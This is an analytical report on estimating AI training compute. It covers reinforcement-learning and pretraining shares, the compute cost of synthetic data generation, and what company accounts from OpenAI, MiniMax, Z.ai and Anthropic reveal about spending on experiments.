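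Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, from May 2026, went into "additional training and RL" on an open base model. The remaining 15% is presumably the base model's own training, so Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as the original developer. The 85% figure does not isolate reinforcement learning, since Cursor's recipe for Composer 2 also included continued pretraining on a large amount of code. This hardly matters for comparisons of training compute, because a figure that covered only the base model would omit both.

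These ratios are unlikely to apply to the largest closed models. Cursor started from pretraining that another company had done, and it focused on programming. Matching the pretraining compute of a model like GPT-4o would take about 13 times as much reinforcement learning as matching that of a base model the size of V3. But Cursor's account shows that a company can productively use more compute for reinforcement learning than was used for pretraining, at least for programming.

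### How Epoch AI estimated GPT-5

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Epoch AI did not have even a multiple to start from. In a thread separate from its longer article on the model, it estimated pretraining compute and assumed that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much. Its median estimate for the total was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If reinforcement learning used about 45% as much compute as pretraining, the geometric mean of 10% and 200%, then the median total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP consists of roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ for pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. By the parameter estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that pretraining figure with about 58 trillion tokens. These values are plausible, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

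The table holds pretraining at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and varies only the reinforcement learning. The last two columns compare the result with two Epoch AI figures for GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its list of large models and more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the thread.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | GPT-5 total (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Relative to GPT-4.5 at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
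| 10% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 59% | 38% |
| 45% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 78% | 50% |
| 100% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 108% | 69% |
| 200% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 162% | 104% |

With the higher figure for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 used less compute across almost the whole range. With the lower figure, GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 if reinforcement learning exceeded about 85% of pretraining compute, which is below the equal split that xAI's wording suggests for Grok 4. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the figure for GPT-4.5, which is also uncertain. Epoch AI marks the 6.4 × 10²⁵ figure as low-precision. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimates that the GPT-4.5 run lasted between 90 and 165 days. That range alone spans nearly a factor of two, and the number of chips and their utilisation add further uncertainty.

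Epoch AI also makes an argument that does not depend on these totals. It says that until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that had needed $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. Total spending falls by almost 90%, while post-training spending rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending.

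According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run in the environments used for reinforcement learning, each change to the recipe needs testing, and good training tasks take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as its data, time and experimental compute allowed.

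This is a convincing explanation of why OpenAI would have wanted to train GPT-5 with less compute, but it is not a measurement of what OpenAI did. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough number based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. The argument is also consistent with a wide range of reinforcement learning compute. A developer that scaled reinforcement learning as far as possible on a mid-sized model could have stopped at 20% of pretraining compute or at 150%.

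### MAI-Thinking-1 and the limits of a step count

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives much better information about pretraining. The model has 35 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, followed by 3.55 trillion in mid-training. By the parameter estimate, the two stages together take 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over twice the compute of V3's pretraining.

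Microsoft AI describes improvement over "many thousands of steps" of reinforcement learning. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined them. The number of steps alone is not enough to calculate reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining compute.

Suppose all the runs together lasted 5,000 steps and used no reference model, so that each token took 8N, or 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. With 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens in each step, reinforcement learning would take 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining and mid-training. With 16,000 rollouts of 30,000 tokens, it would take 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or almost 10%. Both settings are hypothetical, and their results differ by a factor of 48. Calculating the actual model's figure would require the batch size and average rollout length for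 each specialist, as well as the compute used to combine the specialists.

Other parts of the training recipe suggest that the true amount of reinforcement learning was well above that of Phi-4-reasoning, an earlier Microsoft model. Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pretraining and did not distil from other companies' models. It also began reinforcement learning without first training the model on worked reasoning examples. The model therefore had to learn by trial and error what Phi-4-reasoning had partly learned by imitating o3-mini, which probably took many more rollouts.

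### Missing figures and the models of 2026

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute estimate, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates training compute for many other closed models from their benchmark scores, but not for reasoning models, because they use extra compute when they answer and their scores may not relate to training compute in the same way. It still includes them because their developers had enough chips and probably started from very large base models. Their training compute is therefore probably above 10²⁵ FLOP by an unknown amount, and a missing estimate is not a sign that it was small.

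Some of the figures on the list are almost as uncertain. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments from Anthropic that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It converted this to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Epoch AI estimates compute for some other models from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. Errors of that size could mask reinforcement learning that used half as much compute as pretraining, or even the same amount.

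The list's latest entries date from the first half of 2025, so a newer model's absence from it is not evidence about that model's compute. OpenAI's statement about o3 and Amodei's remark are also from 2025, and neither gives a size for a 2026 flagship. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), AJ Kourabi and Patel described the leading laboratories as focused on scaling compute for reinforcement learning, and attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to it. Their account suggests that this compute kept growing but does not give the size of any run.

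Extrapolating from o3 does not give a reliable estimate of reinforcement learning compute in later closed models, because the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If reinforcement learning compute had grown about fourfold a year, in line with overall training compute, it would have increased eightfold in the 18 months after o3's release. If it had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have increased about 30,000-fold. Even starting from the lowest estimate for o3, the faster rate would give more than 10²⁸ FLOP, over 20 times Epoch AI's total for Grok 4. Epoch AI expected the faster rate to end once reinforcement learning approached the scale of the largest training runs, possibly within a year.

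Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives newer outside estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A company's total can set an upper limit on the compute used for one model's reinforcement learning, but it does not show how the company divided its compute among models or between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

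## How much compute goes into synthetic data

Developers generate synthetic data mainly by rewriting web pages for pretraining, writing new textbooks and problems, and producing worked reasoning examples for fine-tuning. In its reports, Nvidia names the models it used for all three and often gives the number of tokens. For its small Nemotron 3 Nano model, generating the main new datasets took at least a tenth as much compute as pretraining. For a much larger model trained on the same data, the ratio could be below 1%. Both ratios would be several times higher if Nvidia discarded most of what it generated.

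### Rewriting web text

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 3.2 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. To get more good text, Nvidia took web pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rewrite them using five prompts. One prompt asked for questions and answers about the page, and another for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

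Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters. Generating the new text therefore took 2 × 3 billion × 2.1 trillion = 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.6% of Nano's pretraining compute. Processing the original pages may have taken the same amount again.

Nvidia doesn't say how much rewritten text it discarded. In a related dataset of foreign web pages that the same model translated into English, a late quality check removed 10.6% of the tokens. Discards on that scale would hardly change the estimate, but the 10.6% excludes lower-scoring translations that Nvidia had already removed, and it doesn't say how many there were.

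The estimate is low mainly because the generator is small, and a larger one might not have helped. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on half original and half rewritten text, varying the size of the generator that rewrote it. The average benchmark score was 15.3 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter generator did better on one complicated prompt, but for most prompts there was no consistent gain above 1 billion. The pattern held when the models being trained had up to 6.2 billion parameters, though all of them trained on only 21 billion tokens.

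Developers have used very different amounts of compute to generate similar datasets. Niklaus and colleagues generated the 486 billion tokens of their own dataset, FinePhrase, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 H100-hours. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, has 400 billion tokens generated with Llama 3.3 70B and took about 352,000 H100-hours, more than twice as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1's post-training. Models trained on FinePhrase scored higher in their tests than models trained on REWIRE, so a large amount of generation compute is weak evidence of better data.

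Generating FinePhrase took 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by the parameter estimate. That is about 3% of what the chips could have performed in that time, or 6% if the model's input was as long as its output. Assuming the same 40% utilisation as for training would overstate the compute by a factor of six to 13.

### New problems, code and textbooks

To create new problems, Nvidia used a much larger generator, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has 22 billion active parameters. Nvidia gave the model passages from scientific web pages and asked it to write a difficult graduate-level question inspired by each one. The model then answered each question without seeing the passage. Nvidia ran this process on 9 million passages but trained only on the output from the first 4.5 million, which produced 4.3 million usable examples and 31.7 billion tokens.

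Writing those 31.7 billion tokens took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Including the answers for all 9 million passages raises this to about 2.9 × 10²¹. The model reasoned for up to 8,192 tokens before it wrote each question, and Nvidia left that reasoning out of the dataset. If the reasoning always reached that limit, it would add another 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the total could be more than four times the estimate from the finished dataset. The dataset has 1.5% as many tokens as the web rewrites, but generating it may have taken almost half as much compute.

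Nvidia's synthetic code probably took more compute than either. Qwen3 32B, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, rewrote Python programs and wrote questions, code reviews and student-teacher dialogues about existing code. Nvidia released this data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on it, gives token counts that add up to 389 billion. If Qwen3 32B wrote every token, this took 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, twice as much as the web rewrites. The true figure may be lower, because some examples probably include original code.

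Some model-written text isn't labeled as synthetic data. Nvidia used Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to clean 428 billion tokens of web pages containing code by removing menus and other clutter and converting equations to a standard format. The German-English report classes this dataset as "actual" rather than synthetic, which fairly describes its content. But if Phi-4 wrote out each cleaned page in full, the cleaning took about as much compute as producing the 2.1 trillion tokens of rewrites.

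| New data for Nemotron 3 Nano | Generator and active parameters | Tokens in dataset | FLOP to write them | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6% |
| Synthetic code | Qwen3 32B, 32 billion | 389 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 5.2% |
| Cleaned code pages | Phi-4, 14 billion | 428 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.5% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 22 billion | 31.7 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
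| Total | – | 2.9 trillion | 5.1 × 10²² | 11% |

The total leaves out the compute used to read the source text, to generate output that was discarded and to produce older datasets. These datasets include about 2 trillion synthetic tokens that Nvidia had already generated for the first version of its web dataset.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than pretraining when the model being trained is small. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens. Models generated its questions, answers and reasoning from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The main model trained on SYNTH has 594 million parameters. Training it on about 157 billion tokens, roughly two passes over the data, took 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The generators that the paper identifies have 8 billion and 12 billion parameters. If models of those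 sizes generated all of SYNTH, generation took 2.3 to 3.4 times as much compute as training this model. Dividing the generation compute equally among the four models that Pleias trained on the dataset would lower the ratio to between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Reasoning examples for fine-tuning

Nvidia names the models that generated most of Nano's fine-tuning data but gives few token counts. Fine-tuning lasted 13,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so it used at most about 215 billion tokens. This includes prompts and repeated passes over the smaller datasets, so the final set contained fewer newly generated tokens than that.

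The generators ranged from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, with about 5 billion active parameters, to DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 37 billion. Generating 215 billion tokens would take 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP with GPT-OSS 120B and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP with DeepSeek-R1-0528, or 0.5% to 3.3% of Nano's pretraining compute. Training on the same tokens took about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. With the larger generator, producing the examples could therefore take almost four times as much compute as fine-tuning on them, and a figure that included only the fine-tuning would omit it.

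Developers also discard a larger share of reasoning examples, because they can check many of the answers. For formal mathematics, Nvidia had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt proofs of 550,000 statements, with up to four independent attempts at each and further rounds of correction. An automatic check passed 920,000 proofs, and Nvidia kept 300,000 of them. Nvidia therefore kept at most a third of all attempts. If the model made all four attempts at every statement, the share was 14%, and counting the corrections would lower it further.

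Using a model to judge text can also take far more compute than generating it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes two datasets of paired answers, one for helpfulness and one for summarisation. Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers and Qwen3 32B judged them. Generation used 517 million tokens, including the prompts, and cost $28, while judging used 7.1 billion tokens and cost $3,164. Judging took about 55 times as many FLOP as generation. An estimate based only on the size of the dataset and the model that wrote it would miss nearly all of the compute.

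### How the share kept and the model's size change the answer

The largest uncertainty in the Nano estimate is how much output Nvidia discarded. For simplicity, the next table assumes the same discarded share for all four datasets. It also compares Nano with Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), this larger model has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia adapted Ultra's data mixture from those of Nano and another model in the series.

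| Share of output kept | Generation relative to Nano's pretraining | Relative to Ultra's pretraining, if it used the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 21% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 106% | 7.7% |

Keeping only 10% is unlikely for rewritten web pages, which mostly need to be readable and accurate. It is more plausible for hard problems, where most attempts may fail. For Nano, 10% to 25% therefore seems reasonable, plus perhaps a few percentage points for reading the source text.

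Ultra's figure is less certain because its training data may include other synthetic data. Web pages, both original and synthetic, make up about 49% of the first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or 9.3 trillion in all. If all those tokens were synthetic and none were repeated, generating them would have taken 0.8% of Ultra's pretraining compute with a model that has 3 billion active parameters, or 6% with one that has 22 billion. Both percentages are generous upper limits for the web text Nvidia kept, since much of it is original and training may have repeated some of it.

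In a smaller experiment, the share of chip-hours spent on synthetic data also fell as the trained model grew. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter generator wrote data for two models. The data pipeline took 26.7% of all chip-hours for the 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. Those shares include training the generator, so generation alone took less.

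### MAI-Base-1, a model without synthetic pretraining data

Microsoft AI, by contrast, banned text generated by language models from both the pretraining and mid-training of MAI-Base-1, the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. Both stages drew on the same collection of web pages, code, books and papers. The company also avoided public training datasets and tried to remove AI-generated text from the pages it collected. It used language models to extract text from some pages, but only to decide which parts of the original to keep.

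Pretraining MAI-Base-1 took 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding mid-training, about 5% less than Ultra. Generating synthetic pretraining data added nothing to MAI-Base-1's compute and probably added between 1% and 8% to Ultra's, depending on which generators Nvidia used and how much of the generated data it discarded. For models of this size, the difference due to synthetic data is smaller than the error in most compute estimates.

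Developers that avoid synthetic text still use compute to prepare data. Microsoft AI used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find documents with similar meanings. If that model processed each of the collection's 29.2 trillion unique tokens once, it used 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.6% of pretraining. That is close to the 0.8% for generating Ultra's data if none was discarded. Nvidia also runs models over its web pages to judge their quality, so counting such work for both developers wouldn't cancel out the difference between them.

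### Who bears the cost

Nvidia generated most of its synthetic data itself, using other companies' open-weight models, so the compute belongs in Nvidia's total for research and development, even though no single model's pretraining figure includes it. An analyst who adds an estimate for synthetic data to a company's research and development total counts that compute twice.

A developer that downloads the data needs no compute to generate it. The German-English model trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens from Nvidia's synthetic sets (9% of its training mixture), counting two passes over each set. Its training-compute figure therefore leaves out the compute Nvidia used to generate them. If an analyst added that compute to the figures for Nano, Ultra and the German-English model and then summed the three, the total would count much of it three times.

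The chain can be longer. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on another Nvidia dataset, which Nvidia generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Under Nvidia's terms, anyone who distributes a model trained on this data must also follow requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The legal obligations pass from one developer to the next without any record of the compute used to generate the data. The EU's rules don't require such a record, because they exclude compute used to generate public data.

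When a developer buys data through another company's interface, the computation runs on the seller's chips, and the developer sees only the bill. *Human or Synthetic?* bases its costs on the prices of Groq, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. The models' sizes and token counts are public, so anyone can calculate that generating the data took about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The prices alone would be a poor guide, since Groq has already changed its price list and no longer lists the same models.

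When a closed model of unknown size generates the data, a compute estimate that assumes 100 billion active parameters is ten times one that assumes 10 billion. The company selling access to the model may also count this compute as ordinary customer use. It is then missing from the buyer's training figure and included in the seller's inference total without a separate label. An analyst who adds an estimate of it to the buyer's figure has to subtract the same amount from the seller's total to avoid counting it twice.

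## What company accounts show about experiments and unreleased models

A company's accounts can show how much it spent on research and development compute, even when outsiders don't know what experiments it ran. Analysts estimate the cost of the final training runs for its released models and subtract that from the total. The remainder went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. It made up between 77% and 90% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai in roughly the following year.

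### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI took its figures for OpenAI's spending from press reports about documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute, amortised (spread across the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It then combined training and research into a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

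Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The release window starts a quarter later than the spending window because companies pay for training some months before a release. Epoch AI put the total for these runs at about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which gives $390 million. For the other models, Epoch started from training FLOP, such as 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4o. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost only $16 million to $80 million.

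The result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption about amortisation. If OpenAI incurred only $1 billion in research compute costs in 2024, the final runs' share rises to 12%, and if it incurred $3 billion, the share falls to 8%. Uncertainty about reinforcement learning doesn't overturn the result either. Epoch AI assumed that the o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as their base models. If they instead took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the high estimate for GPT-4o, at only 10% utilisation, they would cost about $280 million and raise the final runs' share to roughly 15%.

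The estimate is more sensitive to timing, because a model's release date can determine whether a company's largest run counts as a final run. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI did not release the model until early 2025. If the release window had closed at the end of 2024, GPT-4.5 would have counted as an unreleased model, and the share of final runs would have been about 2%.

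The investor documents also included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI considers the totals approximately right because OpenAI must have spent well over $4 billion that year, given that it had about $3.7 billion in revenue and reportedly made a large loss.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5) went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their research and development compute. Most of their models are public too. Denain and Wu could therefore repeat the calculation for Epoch AI in March 2026 with spending figures from prospectuses instead of leaked documents. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

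cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed was 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure for an H800 using 16-bit numbers, or 1.513 × 10¹⁵ for the one model trained with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning ranged from 15% to 35%, and the price ranged from $1.50 to $3. The utilisation range looks realistic for a Chinese developer using H800s, since DeepSeek-V3's pretraining ran at about 23%.

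Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws to see how far the uncertain inputs could move the result. In each draw, they picked one utilisation and one price at random, with 80% of the values inside the stated ranges, and applied both to all the models. They assume that utilisation and price depend mostly on market conditions that affect every run. If so, picking separate values for each model would make the result look more certain than it is, because the errors would partly cancel.

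The companies' bills are fixed in dollars, so the price per chip-hour directly affects the share that went to final runs. If a company paid $1.50 per chip-hour instead of $3, its final runs cost half as much and made up half as large a share of the bill.

| Company | Spending period | Matching releases | R&D compute | Final runs | Uncounted ratio in dollars | Ratio in FLOP if other work had half the utilisation |
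|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $480 million) | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% (about $32 million) | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% (about $27 million) | 7.1 | 3.6 |

The method measures spending, not FLOP, so the last column shows a hypothetical adjustment for the lower utilisation of experiments. If the other work ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, the uncounted ratio in FLOP would be half the ratio in dollars. Final runs would still account for a minority of FLOP at all three companies. They would account for half of MiniMax's FLOP only if its other work ran at less than a third of their utilisation.

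Olmo 3's final runs took 18% of its logged chip-hours, excluding data generation. That share is between those of Z.ai and MiniMax, which makes it less likely that the low shares result from the top-down method. However, a non-profit laboratory that publishes everything may run its experiments differently from a company.

### Weak points in the two Chinese estimates

The share of final runs at MiniMax depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company did not publish. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. Without the Hailuo family, the share of final runs falls to 12.2%, or about $17 million. Adding the low estimate of $5 million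 for Hailuo 02 would raise it to 16%, and adding the high estimate of $51 million would raise it to 48%.

The 12.2% is too low as an estimate for the rest of the company because it leaves out Hailuo's final training but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the total. If Hailuo's share of research compute matched its share of revenue, the figure for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

Denain and Wu describe Hailuo 02 as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, but $18 million is 56% of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. Medians from a simulation need not add up, which may explain some of the difference.

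Z.ai's total leaves out the company's own hardware. The prospectus reports the fees Z.ai paid to outside compute providers for research, but the company also owns and leases some equipment. Denain and Wu think the outside providers supplied most of the compute. Including the equipment would raise the total without changing the estimated cost of the final runs, so the final runs' true share of the total is below 12.3%. If the equipment added a fifth to the total, the share would be about 10%. MiniMax used only cloud services, so its total doesn't have this gap.

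Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning: 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints are about 10% and 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost more than three times as much under the appendix's range. If it took 5% as many FLOP as pretraining, it would cost 11% as much as pretraining with the first range and 36% as much with the second, which would make the total cost of final runs 22% higher. If the published share of spending on final runs for Z.ai came from the first range, the second would raise it to about 15%. If it came from the second, the first would lower it to about 10%. The discrepancy matters more for companies that do a lot of reinforcement learning, but in this example final runs remain well under half of the spending with either range.

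The totals are also hard to reconcile with a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending, which also draws on the prospectuses. It puts MiniMax's research and development compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu give for those nine months plus the previous quarter. For Z.ai, it gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of the $216 million total for the half-year before.

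Z.ai may have increased its spending more than fivefold in six months, or the two analyses may define the category or the period differently. If the twelve-month totals are too low, the shares of final runs are too high. For example, if Z.ai had spent $183 million in each half-year, its share would be 7%. Most of these corrections would strengthen the finding that final runs account for a minority of spending. The main exception is Hailuo 02, which could bring MiniMax's share close to half.

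### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu use the three shares to examine the hypothesis that a company catching up with the frontier needs fewer experiments and can put a larger share of its compute into final runs. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A company further behind can learn from publications and rumours, train on the outputs of leading models, or study how those models behave. Even knowing that something is possible saves effort.

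MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, and there is some evidence that the company learned from a leader's model. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributes to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. But MiniMax's higher share comes largely from a video model, Hailuo, and exchanges with Claude would help it little in training one. Without Hailuo, the 90% interval for MiniMax runs from 6.4% to 23.5%, which includes the central estimates for all three companies.

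The hypothesis could still be true even though Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, because learning a great deal from leaders can make the final run cheaper as well as the experiments. If a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run, a follower that learns enough to halve both saves $50 million, but its final run is still 10% of its total spending.

The remainder also combines experiments with synthetic data generation, which the hypothesis would need to separate. A follower that ran few experiments but generated a lot of synthetic data could have the same remainder as a company that experimented heavily. The companies' accounts also omit some of the compute behind what they learned. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and the compute used to generate them counts toward Anthropic's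 total.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that copying gives followers a large enough advantage to overcome a tenfold difference in compute. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models. Reproducing a result takes time, too. A small academic team needed about seven months to approach the performance of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need another three months for a training run. Epoch AI expects training on a leader's outputs to help more, perhaps reducing the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but calls the evidence patchy.

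MiniMax and Z.ai clearly did not learn enough from others to do without experiments, unless data generation and unreleased models make up most of the remainder. Data from three companies are not enough to show whether the two needed fewer experiments than a leader would have. The sample has only one leader, its figures are from an earlier period, and the two followers' figures support opposite conclusions. The companies also differ in their products, in how fast their spending grew, and probably in what share of their trained models they released. Any of these could produce a difference of ten percentage points.

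### Accounts from 2026

A much larger set of accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the equivalent minimum was $1.20 billion, or about half of the total.

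Some press accounts simplify this split. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish article citing the Financial Times, reports that about a quarter of the capacity serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. That would count free access as research. Internal use is harder to classify, because an employee may use Claude to write training code or to draft a letter. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

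The filing supplies only the first half of the top-down calculation, because Anthropic does not publish the training compute of its models. At $2 per H100-hour and 25% utilisation, final runs would have to total about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to account for half of the $5.93 billion. That is 2.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A share of 9.6%, like OpenAI's in 2024, would correspond to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither total is implausible for a leading developer in 2026, so the filing does not show whether final runs were a minority of Anthropic's research compute. The conversion is also rough, because Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

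Rapid growth makes it harder to match spending with releases. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company, draws on an amended filing from 2 November and puts compute spending at $9.86 billion in the third quarter. Dividing the second quarter's revenue by the reported revenue per dollar of compute gives compute spending of about $5.6 billion for that quarter. Moving a six-month window forward by one quarter would raise the total by 72%, from $8.95 billion to about $15.4 billion. The third quarter also included $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, which a standard range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour may not cover.

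Audited figures support the earlier press-based estimates of Anthropic's total compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or $6.8 billion together. Inc. Russia reports that the draft prospectus gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, about 8% more. This does not confirm Epoch AI's split between research and development and inference. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that, over a longer period, Anthropic's spending grew faster than OpenAI's, which roughly tripled each year.

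OpenAI has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has postponed the listing until 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Those figures imply a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, including about $8 billion for research and development, up from $5 billion in 2024.

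Leaked accounts are broadly consistent with that total. According to figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 statement, relayed by the newsletter capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the company had $34 billion in costs and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The match is approximate because the payments to Microsoft may not all be for compute, and OpenAI also rents from other companies.

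SpaceX, which now includes the developer of Grok, went public in June 2026, but its accounts need different treatment because it owns data centres and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. An analyst who treated all of SpaceX's AI hardware as its own research compute would count other developers' work as experiments for Grok. Accounts also usually spread the purchase price of owned hardware over several years, so the annual charge cannot be compared directly with the cost of final runs priced at hourly rental rates.

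## What controlled experiments show about the value of reinforcement-learning compute

Experiments show that a FLOP of reinforcement learning does not improve a model by the same amount as a FLOP of pretraining. The value of reinforcement-learning compute depends on how much of it a model has already had, how the developer uses it, what the tasks are, and how much pretraining came before. Adding the FLOP from both stages therefore gives a correct count of the arithmetic but an unreliable comparison of what models can do.

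### A curve with a ceiling

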